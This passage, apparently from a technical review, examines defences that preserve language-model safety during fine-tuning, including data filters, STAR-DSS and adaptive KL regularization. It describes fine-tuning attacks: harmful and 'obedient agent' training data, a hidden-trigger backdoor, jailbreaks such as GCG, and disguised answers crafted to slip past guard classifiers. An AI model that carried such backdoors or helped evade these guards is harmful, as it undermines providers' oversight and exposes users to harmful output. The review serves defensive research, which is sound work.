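|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 examples | 61.75% | 80.50% |
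| A fifth removed by GradSafe, an older gradient method | 58.25% | 78.75% |
| A fifth removed by DataShield | 32.50% | 47.00% |

The experiments did not include a run with a random fifth of the training data removed, so part of the gain could come from training on fewer examples. That part is probably small, since GradSafe removed just as many and barely helped. DataShield also performed best on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, but the same rows of figures appear under different models in those results. This looks like a copying error, so the Llama-3.1 figures are safer to rely on.

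Even with the best filter, the model complied with 47% of harmful requests after training on Dolly, more than four times the original rate. Removing the worst fifth of the examples evidently doesn't remove the cause. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that every example makes the model slightly more likely to comply, and that these effects add up. If that is right, no cut-off separates dangerous examples from safe ones, and a developer who filters more strictly gives up training data in exchange for safety.

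Filtering could make the model less useful. In Dolly, the high-scoring examples were mostly brainstorming and open-ended questions with long answers, while the low-scoring ones were classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied text. A company that wants a better brainstorming assistant would discard the examples it most needs. The experiments measured only safety, so they don't show how well the models trained on filtered data did their tasks. They also don't rule out that a model trained on very short answers looks safe partly because it has learned to say little.

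### Tracing unsafe answers back through gradients

In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues used gradients again, this time on a far larger dataset: Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples. *Follow the Gradient* scores each example by how closely its gradient matches the gradients of known unsafe answers, in this case 43,469 responses from the SafeRLHF dataset.

The obstacle is size. A gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so storing one per example is out of the question. The researchers compress it in stages. They use a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and compute gradients only for its last four blocks of layers. In each layer, a random projection shrinks the gradient to a 32 by 32 matrix while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients. They then approximate this matrix by the product of two vectors, u and v, which takes 64 stored numbers instead of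 1,024. The similarity between a training example and an unsafe answer is

similarity = Σ (u · u′) × (v · v′)

summed over layers, where u′ and v′ belong to the unsafe answer. To save more work, they group the unsafe answers into clusters and compare each training example with the cluster centres. In a separate check on emergent misalignment, where training on insecure code makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways, this kind of score told insecure code from secure code with an AUROC of 0.865 for one model and only 0.604 for another.

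They removed the highest-scoring fifth of Tulu 3, fine-tuned four models on the rest, and compared the results with those from other ways of removing a fifth. Their language-model judge, which scored each example's content for safety, serves as the guard here. The table shows the attack success rate under GCG, a standard automated jailbreak, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Unfiltered | Random fifth removed | Judge's fifth removed | He, Xia and Henderson's score | Reddy and colleagues' score |
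|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

For the three smaller models, filtering by content did about as well as filtering at random, while filtering by the gradient score cut the attack success rate by 7 to 11 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of "up to 22%" is the relative cut for Qwen, from 47.7% to 37.0%. At 8 billion parameters, the judge helped, and the gradient score's lead over it shrank to less than 2 points. Against ActorBreaker, a multi-turn jailbreak, the gradient score improved results by only 3 to 7 points.

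These percentages are not comparable with DataShield's, which measure compliance with plain requests rather than resistance to a jailbreak. "Unfiltered" means the model after fine-tuning on all of Tulu 3. The results table has no row for the models before fine-tuning, so readers cannot tell how much safety loss the filter prevented, or whether unfiltered fine-tuning caused any.

The gradient score seems to respond to something other than subject matter. Tulu 3 contains three collections of maths problems, and the judge removed almost the same share of each, between 15.4% and 15.6%. The gradient score removed 7.9% of one and 19.4% of another. Within the collections, it tended to remove solutions in which Python code had crashed, simple requests to write a Python function, and story problems solved in prose. It more often kept problems whose answers set them up with algebra. Reddy and colleagues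 suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they stress that these patterns are suggestive and that they have not tested whether such examples cause the damage.

The studies disagree on what an eroding example looks like, so a developer has no agreed description to write into a guard's instructions. He, Xia and Henderson found lists and maths questions, while DataShield's high-scoring examples had long, open-ended answers. Reddy and colleagues found direct answers, and in about half of the larger parts of Tulu 3, the examples they removed were clearly shorter than those they kept. Differences in datasets and models may explain some of the disagreement. For now, reading the text isn't enough to find these examples, and a developer needs access to a model's activations or gradients.

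DataShield's filter relies on the reference model, and Reddy and colleagues' filter relies on a separate small model, so neither measures how the fine-tuned model turns out.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All of these filters also score one example at a time. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue that no such check can detect harm that arises only from examples taken together.

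A guard may miss training examples that pass on harmful behavior, because their content can look harmless. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that one language model, the student, can pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated text written by another, the teacher. They called this subliminal learning. In one experiment, they gave the teacher a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. After fine-tuning on the lists, the student also favored owls. The effect also appeared with a teacher that gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered its number lists and a guard would have had no reason to flag any that remained.

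The effect depends on a condition: the student and the teacher must start from the same model, or from very similar ones. A short calculation shows why. Suppose both start with the same weights, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change when its weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights by

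step = learning rate × JᵀJΔ

The part of this step that lies in the direction of Δ is proportional to

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which is a square and so is never negative. Whatever the input was, learning to copy the teacher's outputs never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, and it moves the student towards them whenever the outputs differ at all. The input can be a list of numbers or a maths problem, because the argument makes no use of its content. If the student starts from unrelated weights, the difference between the two models' outputs no longer equals JΔ, and the argument fails.

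The calculation covers one small step and a small Δ, so it explains the direction of the effect but not its size. Answers written by people or by a model from an unrelated family don't meet the condition, but answers generated by another version of the model being fine-tuned do, and using these is a common way to produce training data cheaply. For a developer who does this, knowing which model wrote the answers and whether that model was safe gives information that no guard could extract from the text.

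## Experiments that weight each part of a response by the guard's score

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose STAR-DSS as an alternative to filtering in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*. The method keeps every training example but trains differently on the safe and unsafe parts of each one. The model learns to imitate the parts the guard rates safe, while a KL penalty holds it close to the reference model on the parts the guard rates unsafe. In their experiments, this preserved safety much better than filtering with the same guard, although their supporting theorem explains little of that success.

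### Scoring unfinished answers

STAR-DSS runs the guard on unfinished answers before training begins:

1. Split the training answer into chunks of M tokens. With M = 5, the value used in most of the experiments, a 200-token answer has 40 chunks.
2. Give the guard the prompt and the answer up to the end of the first chunk.
3. Turn the gap between the guard's "safe" and "unsafe" logits into a STAR score.
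4. Repeat with the answer up to the end of the second chunk, and so on to the end.
5. Store the scores for use during training.

Peng and colleagues illustrate this with an answer they wrote themselves. The prompt asks for a script to exploit a database, and the answer refuses, offers a script for robbing a bank's customers, then refuses again. The score from Llama Guard 3 8B rises during the first refusal, drops sharply at the script and rises again at the end.

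They also averaged the scores over whole datasets, using Granite Guardian 3.1 2B. The average stayed near zero from start to finish on PureBad, the set of 100 harmful examples, and near one on the GSM8K maths problems. When they added misleading text to the end of the PureBad answers, the average stayed low until that text began. With a safe-sounding opening, the average started high and fell once the harmful part began.

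The score is only the guard's rating of the text so far, although Peng and colleagues interpret it as a forecast of whether the answer will stay safe if it continues. The rating can also be wrong. At the end of the database example, the answer still contains the harmful script, so a high score there is a mistake. This mistake does little damage in training because the script has already received its own low score.

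### The loss, worked through

Each token takes the STAR score of its chunk, and the loss is

loss = Σ [ STAR × imitation loss + (1 − STAR) × λ × KL ]

summed over the tokens of the answer. The imitation loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss for that token. The constant λ sets the strength of the KL penalty, and Peng and colleagues used 0.5.

Take an answer of three chunks like the one above, with a refusal, a harmful script and another refusal:

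| Chunk | Logit gap (safe − unsafe) | STAR score | Weight on imitation | Weight on KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Harmful script | −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Refusal | +2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.06 |

Suppose each chunk has five tokens. The model assigns fairly high probability to the refusals, with an imitation loss of 1 per token, and low probability to the script, with a loss of 4 per token. In ordinary fine-tuning, the total loss is 5 + 20 + 5 = 30, and two thirds of it comes from the script. With the STAR weights, the total is about 4.4 + 0.95 + 4.4, or 9.8, and the script contributes only a tenth. The KL term is zero at the first step, when the two models are still identical, and grows as they diverge.

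A small calculation shows how far the penalty lets the model move. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful token a probability of 1% and puts the other 99% on a refusal. If training minimised the loss at that one position and nowhere else, the harmful token would end up with a probability of

- about 6% if the STAR score is 0.05
- about 45% if the score is 0.5
- over 99.9% if the score is 0.88

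Ordinary fine-tuning would push it to 100%. The weighting therefore limits what the model learns from a harmful passage if the guard detects it, but gives almost no protection if the guard confidently rates the passage safe.

Deep Token also varies its weights across a response, but they are fixed in advance and are strongest on the second to fifth tokens of every answer. An attacker can get around it with a harmless opening longer than five tokens. STAR-DSS sets its weights from the guard's scores, so an attacker has no fixed position to avoid.

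### What the theorem guarantees

Peng and colleagues also offer a guarantee. Let harm(model) be the probability that a model's response is harmful, averaged over some set of prompts. Their theorem states that

harm(trained model) ≤ harm(reference model) + √(2ε) + δ

where ε is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses, averaged over the prompts, and δ is the guard's worst-case false negative rate on a chunk. They read this as saying that stronger regularisation or a more accurate guard makes the trained model safer.

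The guard term turns out to be unnecessary. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that two distributions with divergence KL can't differ by more than √(KL/2) in the probability they give to any event. If the event is "the response is harmful", averaging over prompts gives

harm(trained model) ≤ harm(reference model) + √(ε/2)

This bound is tighter because its KL term is half the size and it has no δ. Peng and colleagues derive it in their appendix, but then loosen √(ε/2) to √(2ε) "for tidiness" and add the guard's error, δ, which makes the theorem weaker than a step in its own proof. They are also inconsistent about why δ is needed. In a remark, they say the Pinsker step covers only text the guard passes as safe, but in the proof they apply it to responses in which the guard flags at least one chunk. Pinsker's inequality holds for both, so δ is unnecessary.

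The tighter bound applies to any pair of models, regardless of how they were trained. It supports using a KL penalty because it explains why staying close to a safe model keeps a model safe, but it gives no reason to weight that penalty by a guard's score.

Even the tighter bound says something useful only when the model has barely moved. GPT-4o, the judge in these experiments, rated 9.8% of the original model's AdvBench answers unsafe. Harm can't exceed 100%, so the bound becomes vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out, when

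√(ε/2) ≥ 0.902, or ε ≥ 1.63

For the theorem's own version, this happens at an ε of about 0.41, even with a perfect guard. These values are totals for a whole response, with the divergence summed over its tokens. Swapping a 90% chance of a refusal for a 90% chance of "Sure" adds 1.76 at a single token. Guaranteeing that harm rises by no more than one percentage point would require an ε below 0.0002.

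The meaning of δ is another problem. A guard run in this way is deterministic, so it either always flags a given chunk or always passes it. If "worst-case" means the harmful chunk that the guard handles worst, a single miss makes δ equal to 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing for any real guard. An average miss rate would be smaller, but it would have to be measured on harmful text written by the fine-tuned model. Granite Guardian's 3% miss rate was measured on PureBad, which other people wrote before training started.

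The KL divergence in the theorem also differs from the one in the loss. The theorem's ε measures the divergence between the trained model and the reference model on responses that the trained model itself writes to the prompts used to measure harm. The loss measures divergence on fixed training answers to the user's prompts and gives almost no weight to passages that the guard rates safe. A model could therefore match the reference model closely on all the flagged training text and still diverge from it on a harmful request that the data didn't cover.

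The appendix tries to close this gap with a lemma:

ε ≤ average loss / (λ × smallest value of 1 − STAR)

Its proof wrongly treats an average over the training answers as an average over the model's own responses. The limit is also too loose to be useful. In the three-chunk example, the loss starts at 9.8 and the smallest value of 1 − STAR is 0.12, so the lemma would allow an ε of up to about 164, a hundred times the level at which the tighter bound becomes vacuous. A chunk with a STAR score close to 1, as most maths answers have, would push the limit towards infinity.

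None of this shows that STAR-DSS fails. It means that the case for the method rests on the experiments.

### Training on 100 harmful examples

In the main experiment, Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on PureBad with STAR-DSS, using Granite Guardian 3.1 2B as the guard and no trusted safe examples.

| Training method | HEx-PHI safety score | AdvBench safety score | Unsafe AdvBench answers out of 520 |
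|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 75.45% | 90.19% | 51 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.85% | 3.27% | 503 |
| Deep Token | 35.76% | 51.54% | 252 |
| Filtering | 56.36% | 79.23% | 108 |
| STAR-DSS | 72.12% | 89.42% | 55 |

After fine-tuning with STAR-DSS, the model gave 4 more unsafe answers on AdvBench and 11 more on HEx-PHI than it did before fine-tuning. Filtering with the same guard led to 57 more on AdvBench and 63 more on HEx-PHI.

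The paper's headline claim is that STAR-DSS outperforms filtering, the strongest baseline, by 20.41%. This figure is the mean of two relative gains. STAR-DSS scores 72.12 on HEx-PHI, 27.96% more than filtering's 56.36, and 89.42 on AdvBench, 12.86% more than filtering's 79.23. In percentage points, the gains are 15.8 and 10.2, with a mean of 13.0.

With data like this, the best possible result is a model that learns nothing. A provider who rejected the whole dataset would keep the original model and its score of 90.19%. The experiment tests how well a defence limits damage when the provider trains on it anyway, and it can't show whether the model learns anything useful.

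The advantage of STAR-DSS over filtering could have two sources. Peng and colleagues attribute it to the scoring of partial answers. The guard passed three of the 100 examples when it read them whole, but it may have given low scores to parts of those three. The other possible source is the 97 examples that the guard caught, which filtering discards, leaving the model to train on the other three alone. STAR-DSS keeps the 97 and applies the KL penalty to them, so the model is trained to keep behaving like the reference model on 97 harmful prompts. At the first token of an answer the penalty depends only on the prompt, so it directly preserves the model's tendency to open with a refusal.

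To separate the two explanations, a control run could give each answer a single score, apply that score to every token, and keep the KL penalty. If this did as well as STAR-DSS, the partial scores would be unnecessary. The main comparison doesn't include such a run. The KL explanation does fit another result. After fine-tuning on maths problems mixed with 5% harmful examples, STAR-DSS kept an AdvBench score of 95.00%, compared with 55.19% for filtering.

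### Weaker guards

If the KL penalty on caught examples does most of the work, the method should tolerate a guard that misses more of them. Peng and colleagues repeated the all-harmful experiment with four guards:

| Guard | PureBad examples missed | HEx-PHI safety score | AdvBench safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 3% | 72.12% | 89.42% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 3% | 72.12% | 85.58% |
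| Llama Guard 3 1B | 15% | 69.09% | 87.88% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 18% | 75.45% | 90.19% |

The STAR-DSS paper reports that using a guard that misses more lowers the AdvBench score by 22.88 points with filtering, but by only 3.84 with STAR-DSS. These two numbers come from different pairs of guards. The filtering result compares Granite Guardian 2B, which has a 3% miss rate, with Llama Guard 8B, which has an 18% miss rate. The STAR-DSS result compares the two Granite guards, which both have a 3% miss rate. When Llama Guard 8B replaced Granite Guardian 2B, STAR-DSS gained 0.77 points.

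The corrected comparison is better for STAR-DSS than the published one, but it undermines the claim that a lower miss rate goes with better safety. The guard that missed the most produced the safest model on both test sets. Each guard had only one training run, so the differences may be mostly chance. The 3.84 points are 20 answers out of 520, a little under two standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, and chance differences between training runs would add to the uncertainty.

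The model in the last row of the table also has exactly the same safety scores as the original model on both test sets. Its scores on general knowledge tests differ slightly, so it isn't simply an untrained copy. The match could be a coincidence, but it makes this row weak evidence that STAR-DSS works well with a poor guard.

### Other models, data and attacks

The experiments cover six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba, all trained on PureBad. With guard weighting, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 99.81% on AdvBench both before and after training, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced its score to 3.27%. Deep Token, which its developers had tuned for this model, reached 95.38%, compared with 51.54% on the smaller Llama. Its low score in the main experiment may therefore be partly due to settings that didn't suit the model used there.

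After STAR-DSS training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's AdvBench score rose from 73.65% to 86.15% and its HEx-PHI score from 61.82% to 80.00%. These increases are too large to be sampling error on the test prompts, and the training objective doesn't explain them. The KL penalty only pulls the model back towards the reference model, and the imitation term, where it has any weight, rewards copying the harmful answers. Neither rewards the model for refusing more often than it did before. Something else in the training or testing must have raised the scores, and the same unknown effect could be inflating the results for other models.

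On two other harmful datasets, STAR-DSS again brought the small Llama model close to its original safety or above it:

| Training data | AdvBench after ordinary fine-tuning | AdvBench after STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 5.0% | 95.96% |
| HH-RLHF (multi-turn conversations) | 32.12% | 88.46% |

Peng and colleagues also varied the harmful share of the data. The AdvBench score stayed between 98.46% and 99.62% when 0% to 80% of the data was harmful, and it was 89.42% when all of it was. The rest of each mixture appears to have been examples of safe behaviour, because the scores at 80% are identical to those from a separate experiment in which the provider added trusted safe examples to PureBad. A typical customer's data contains few such examples, so the method may not score as well on customer data that is partly harmful.

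Trusted safe examples also remove most of STAR-DSS's advantage over filtering. In that separate experiment, STAR-DSS scored 93.03% on HEx-PHI and 99.62% on AdvBench, while filtering scored 91.52% and 99.23%. The differences are five answers and two answers, so a provider with good safe data gains little here from the more complicated method.

The stronger evidence for scoring partial answers comes from tests with disguised harmful text, which a customer might submit for fine-tuning. Adding misleading text to the end of each answer made the filter ineffective, but Peng and colleagues report that the model trained with STAR-DSS stayed much safer, because the harmful chunks had received low scores before that text began. They also tested answers with a safe-sounding opening. After ordinary fine-tuning on those examples, the model refused and then gave instructions for a denial-of-service attack.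 Deep Token did no better, but the model trained with STAR-DSS refused without going on to give instructions.

In the example the paper prints, a hidden trigger phrase in the prompts didn't help the attacker, since the guard could still score the harmful answers paired with it. The model refused the same denial-of-service request with the trigger present.

A more determined attacker would look for an opening that keeps the guard's score high throughout the answer. The tests don't cover that case, because the opening they used lost its effect as soon as the harmful part started. The one-token calculation suggests the outcome would be bad, because a harmful passage with a score of 0.88 is trained on almost as strongly as in ordinary training.

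There is still little independent evidence on STAR-DSS. *Surgery* (2026) proposes a defence based on the model's attention patterns and uses STAR-DSS as one of its baselines. *Optimus* (2025) presents a defence for conversational models and also compares it with STAR-DSS, leaving out Deep Token and another defence, Lisa, on the grounds that STAR-DSS outperforms them. Other researchers evidently take the method seriously, but a team comparing it with its own defence has little reason to check why it works. There seems to be no published replication of the all-harmful experiment and no independent test of whether the partial scores are needed.

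### Scores that stay fixed while the model changes

"Dynamic" in the method's full name, dynamic safety shaping, refers to scores that vary from one part of an answer to the next. The scores stay fixed during training because the guard reads only the customer's prompts and answers. Peng and colleagues point out that a provider can therefore compute them once and store them. Each chunk keeps the same score even if the model stops refusing harmful requests.

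The KL term depends on the current model, so one part of the loss responds to drift. But it measures drift only on the training text, and mainly where the guard has flagged that text. A provider who watched the KL term during training would learn that the model's predictions had changed on certain passages, but not how the model now answers a request for malware.

STAR-DSS protects least when the data looks harmless. If every STAR score is close to 1, the weight on the KL penalty is close to zero, and the loss is nearly the ordinary fine-tuning loss. At a score of 0.99, for example, the imitation loss has a weight of 0.99 and the KL penalty a weight of 0.005. Datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which damaged safety in other experiments although they contain nothing for a guard to flag, should therefore do nearly as much damage with STAR-DSS as without it. Peng and colleagues list harmless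 data among the risks of fine-tuning, but their main tests all include harmful examples or trusted safe ones. Under STAR-DSS, both kinds help preserve the model's refusals, and a customer's harmless dataset may contain neither.

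## Experiments that tighten regularization when a classifier reports risk

STAR-DSS nearly switches off the KL penalty on text that its guard rates safe. Goel and colleagues' adaptive regularization instead keeps a minimum penalty on every batch of training examples and raises it when a classifier reports risk. In their tests on openly harmful data, it kept five models close to their original safety. However, a strong fixed penalty did about as well on the two models they tried it on, and adaptive regularization protected some models much less when the training data looked harmless.

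### From a risk score to a penalty

The classifier gives each batch a risk score s between 0 and 1, which sets the weight of the KL penalty:

β = βmin + (βmax − βmin) × s

The task loss gets the remaining weight, 1 − β. Goel and colleagues use bounds of 0.1 and 0.9, so β = 0.1 + 0.8 × s.

A short calculation shows how much this restrains the model. In the version of the penalty given in their appendix, p in the KL formula is the reference model and q is the model in training. The two parts of the loss then merge, and the loss at a token is lowest when the model's probabilities match the blend

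(1 − β) × training answer + β × reference model

Suppose the training answer contains a harmful token to which the reference model gives a probability of 1%:

| Risk score s | KL weight β | Task weight | Harmful token's final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 11% |

At its minimum, the penalty does little to stop the model from learning a harmful answer.

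Goel and colleagues also offer an optional smoothing step, so that β doesn't jump from batch to batch:

smoothed s = λ × previous smoothed s + (1 − λ) × s

The paper doesn't report a value for λ. If λ were 0.9, a single harmful batch after a long run of harmless ones would raise the smoothed score from 0 to only 0.1. β would then be 0.18 instead of 0.9, and the probability of the harmful token in the example would move toward 82% instead of 11%. The smoothed score would pass 0.5 only after seven harmful batches in a row.

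Averaging scores within a batch also dilutes the signal. If 1% of the data is harmful and batches hold eight examples, about 93% of the harmful examples share their batch only with harmless ones. The average score of such a batch is about 0.125, which gives a β of 0.2 without smoothing and 0.11 with it. The method allows each example to have its own β without smoothing, which would avoid both problems.

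### Two sources of the risk score

One version of the method gets its score from a probe on the frozen reference model. The most informative layer differs between models, so the probe scores several layers and pools the results. The probe uses only the prompt, so a harmful request gets the same high score whether the training answer complies or refuses.

The other version uses the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b as a judge. It rates a response's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and s is (rating − 1) / 4. Goel and colleagues say the judge scores outputs from both the reference model and the model in training just before each batch's loss is computed, but they give no rule for combining the two scores. Elsewhere they write that both versions compute all their scores once, before training begins. If so, the judge can't have scored any outputs the model generated during training, and it monitors the run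 no better than the probe does.

A judge that scores the model's own answers during training can track how the model changes, but it reacts late. At the first step, the model still refuses a harmful training prompt. The judge rates the refusal 1, so s is 0, β is 0.1, and the penalty barely limits how much the model learns from the harmful answer. The penalty increases only after the model's own answers have become harmful. The probe flags the same prompt from the start, but it doesn't measure whether the penalty is working.

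Placing the probe on the model being fine-tuned would not solve this. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples, then fitted new probes to the fine-tuned models. In the late layers, these probes separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.97, but the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in a security test.

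### Training on harmful examples alone

In their main test, Goel and colleagues trained five models for 20 passes over 300 harmful prompts and answers from HEx-PHI. They compared their method with constrained fine-tuning (labeled Deep Token in the STAR-DSS experiments), which restrains the first few tokens of every answer most strongly. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI.

| Model | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Constrained | Adaptive |
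|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.35% | 97.27% | 5.33% | 1.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33% | 96.92% | 4.33% | 3.67% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.00% | 96.27% | 6.67% | 6.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.05% | 96.92% | 13.67% | 5.69% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.72% | 96.91% | 14.00% | 9.06% |

Both defences prevented most of the damage. The adaptive method beat constrained fine-tuning by 11 to 24 answers out of 300 on Phi and the two Qwen models and by two answers on the larger Llama, but had no lead on the smaller Llama.

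Every training example in this test is harmful, so an accurate classifier reports a risk near 1 every time and β stays near 0.9. A program that always output 1 would have the same effect. Goel and colleagues ran nearly this experiment when choosing their bounds. With β fixed at 0.9 and no classifier, the attack success rate was 9.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, almost exactly the adaptive method's results. Replacing the probe with the judge changed the rate by at most about 0.3 percentage points. Their conclusion that the benefit comes from the regularization and not from the particular classifier is fair, but on this data the benefit doesn't seem to require a classifier at all.

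They also prove that adaptive weighting can't do worse than any fixed weight, assuming the method knows each example's true risk and picks the best β for it. They point out that the advantage disappears when the best β is the same for every example, which is nearly the case for an all-harmful dataset.

A second theorem, for imperfect classifiers, bounds the loss in performance in terms of the average gap between reported and true risk. Goel and colleagues cite rank correlations of at least 0.95 between their classifiers' scores and human ratings as evidence that this gap is small. But rank correlation measures only whether the scores put examples in the right order. A classifier that always reported a tenth of the true risk would have a perfect rank correlation, but β would never rise above 0.18.

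The training and test prompts also appear to be the same, since Goel and colleagues use a version of HEx-PHI with 300 instructions and train on 300 pairs from it. They checked only the data used to fit the probe for overlap with the test sets. Some of the 97% after plain fine-tuning may therefore be memorised answers. The low rates under the adaptive method come from prompts on which the penalty had directly held the model to its old behaviour, so they don't show that the protection extends to other requests.

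Results on other test sets are better evidence for that. These are averages over the five models:

| Test set | Plain fine-tuning | Constrained | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 85.3% | 10.9% | 9.5% |
| SORRY-Bench | 74.5% | 14.3% | 10.5% |
| BeaverTails | 40.9% | 3.7% | 2.0% |

The protection carries over, though constrained fine-tuning is only 1 to 4 points behind. Goel and colleagues don't give the models' rates on these sets before fine-tuning, so the remaining safety loss is unknown. The rates also depend heavily on how answers are scored. Phi's rate on HEx-PHI after adaptive training is 13.3% in this comparison, eight times the 1.67% in the main one.

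A classifier can help more when most of the data is harmless, because it can relax the penalty on the harmless part. When Goel and colleagues mixed 1% to 9% harmful examples into Alpaca, attack success was 63% to 95% after plain fine-tuning, 3% to 12% with the constrained method and 1% to 9% with their own method. These figures need checking because, for three of the five models, the two defences differ by exactly 4.00 percentage points in 14 of 15 comparisons, which is very unlikely for separately trained models. The experiment also has no run with β fixed at 0.9, which might have been just as safe. If so, the classifier's benefit would be letting the model learn more of its task.

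### Training data with nothing to flag

Goel and colleagues also repeated Qi and colleagues' "absolutely obedient agent" attack, this time with 100 examples. In one of them, the user asks how to send an email, and the model declares its obedience and explains. These are the attack success rates on HEx-PHI:

| Model | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Constrained | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2.44% | 18.00% | 12.00% | 8.00% |
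| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00% | 19.67% | 2.67% | 0.83% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00% | 4.33% | 1.00% | 3.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.44% | 22.83% | 20.17% | 16.00% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.33% | 20.67% | 16.50% | 15.84% |

The attack did less damage here than it did to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the adaptive method also worked less well than it did on the all-harmful data, where it prevented more than 96% of the rise in attack success for every model. Here it prevented about a third of the rise for the two Qwen models, and it did worse than constrained fine-tuning on the smaller Llama.

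This is likely because the probe detects no harmful intent in a question about email, so β stays near its minimum of 0.1. That is a guess, since Goel and colleagues don't report the risk scores for these examples, and the obedience instruction in the system prompt might have raised some of them.

The GSM8K results support the same conclusion. After training on these harmless maths problems, Phi complied with 29.00% of harmful requests under plain fine-tuning and 19.00% under the adaptive method, compared with about 1% before any fine-tuning. The adaptive method kept the rate below 3% for the two Llama models, so the minimum penalty seems to be enough for some models but not others.

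The provider can avoid depending on the customer's prompts by supplying its own. Tian and colleagues do this with eight fixed harmful requests, each paired with a trusted refusal. At every update, their method keeps the model's first-token probabilities on these requests close to the reference model's and trains the model on the whole refusal. The method needs no risk score. It cut attack success by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning on harmful data.

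They train on the whole refusal because a refusal opening did not reliably prevent harmful content. After harmful fine-tuning of one model, they looked at 32 requests for which the model assigned at least 90% probability to a refusal opening. On 22 of them, it began by refusing and then produced harmful content. This is a problem for any defence or monitor that focuses on the first few tokens.

### A hidden trigger

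Goel and colleagues also repeated Qi and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack. Their training data contained 150 harmful prompts answered with refusals, and 150 harmful prompts that included the trigger phrase and were given harmful answers. They trained the model for 20 passes and tested it on 150 HEx-PHI questions, with and without the phrase.

| Model | Before, no trigger | Plain, no trigger | Plain, with trigger | Adaptive, no trigger | Adaptive, with trigger |
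|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 6.89% | 8.00% | 10.00% | 6.67% | 8.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.00% | 4.67% | 91.67% | 1.67% | 3.67% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.00% | 2.67% | 94.67% | 2.67% | 7.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.97% | 3.33% | 93.33% | 12.33% | 13.00% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.94% | 2.67% | 90.33% | 12.67% | 18.00% |

The attack failed on Phi, and the paper doesn't explain why. On the other four models, the adaptive method has its clearest lead over constrained fine-tuning, under which attacks with the trigger succeeded 21% to 46% of the time.

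As in the original attack, testing without the trigger reveals almost nothing. Without it, harmful answers from the plainly fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3 to 7 out of 150, and even a perfect judge would need about 560 responses per checkpoint to detect a rise of that size reliably. With the trigger, the model complied more than 90% of the time. For the Qwen models, testing without the trigger would be misleading, because it would show a large improvement in safety.

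The customer's own prompts do contain the trigger, so a judge that scored the model's answers to them during fine-tuning would encounter it in half of this dataset, even if nobody knew what to look for.

Without the trigger, both Qwen models were less safe after adaptive training (12% to 13%) than after plain fine-tuning (about 3%). The penalty may also have stopped them from learning to refuse. Half of the dataset consists of refusals, which plain fine-tuning taught the models to imitate. A probe that reads only the prompt assigns a high risk score to a harmful request even when the training response is a refusal, so the penalty keeps the model close to the reference model's less safe behaviour.

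As a rough check, the blend formula predicts that the models will keep nine tenths of their original harmful rate if β is 0.9 and each answer counts as a single choice between refusing and complying. That would be 15% for the larger model and 17% for the smaller, and the observed rates are a little lower. The Llama models started at 2% and had little left to learn, which would explain why they show no similar gap.

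The evidence for this explanation is still thin. The adaptive result for Qwen2.5-3B had a standard deviation of 8.5 points across runs, almost as large as the gap. The paper also doesn't specify which classifier it used in this test, and the explanation fits the probe much better than the judge, which would give a refusal a low risk score. Scoring each prompt together with its training answer, as STAR-DSS does, would test the explanation directly, because the penalty would then relax on refusals. If the explanation is right, the Qwen models should then become about as safe without the trigger as they did under plain fine-tuning.

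### Letting the model's own answers set the balance

Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, build their method, AWARE, around answers from the model in training. For each training prompt:

1. The model in training writes four responses.
2. A verifier, by default the general-purpose model Gemma 3 12B, scores each response for safety from 0 to 1.
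3. If the mean score is below 0.3 and the standard deviation below 0.15, the model is reliably unsafe on this prompt. The method replaces the training answer with a refusal suited to the request.
4. Otherwise, a gate between 0 and 1 divides the update between imitating the training answer and making the model's safer responses more likely.

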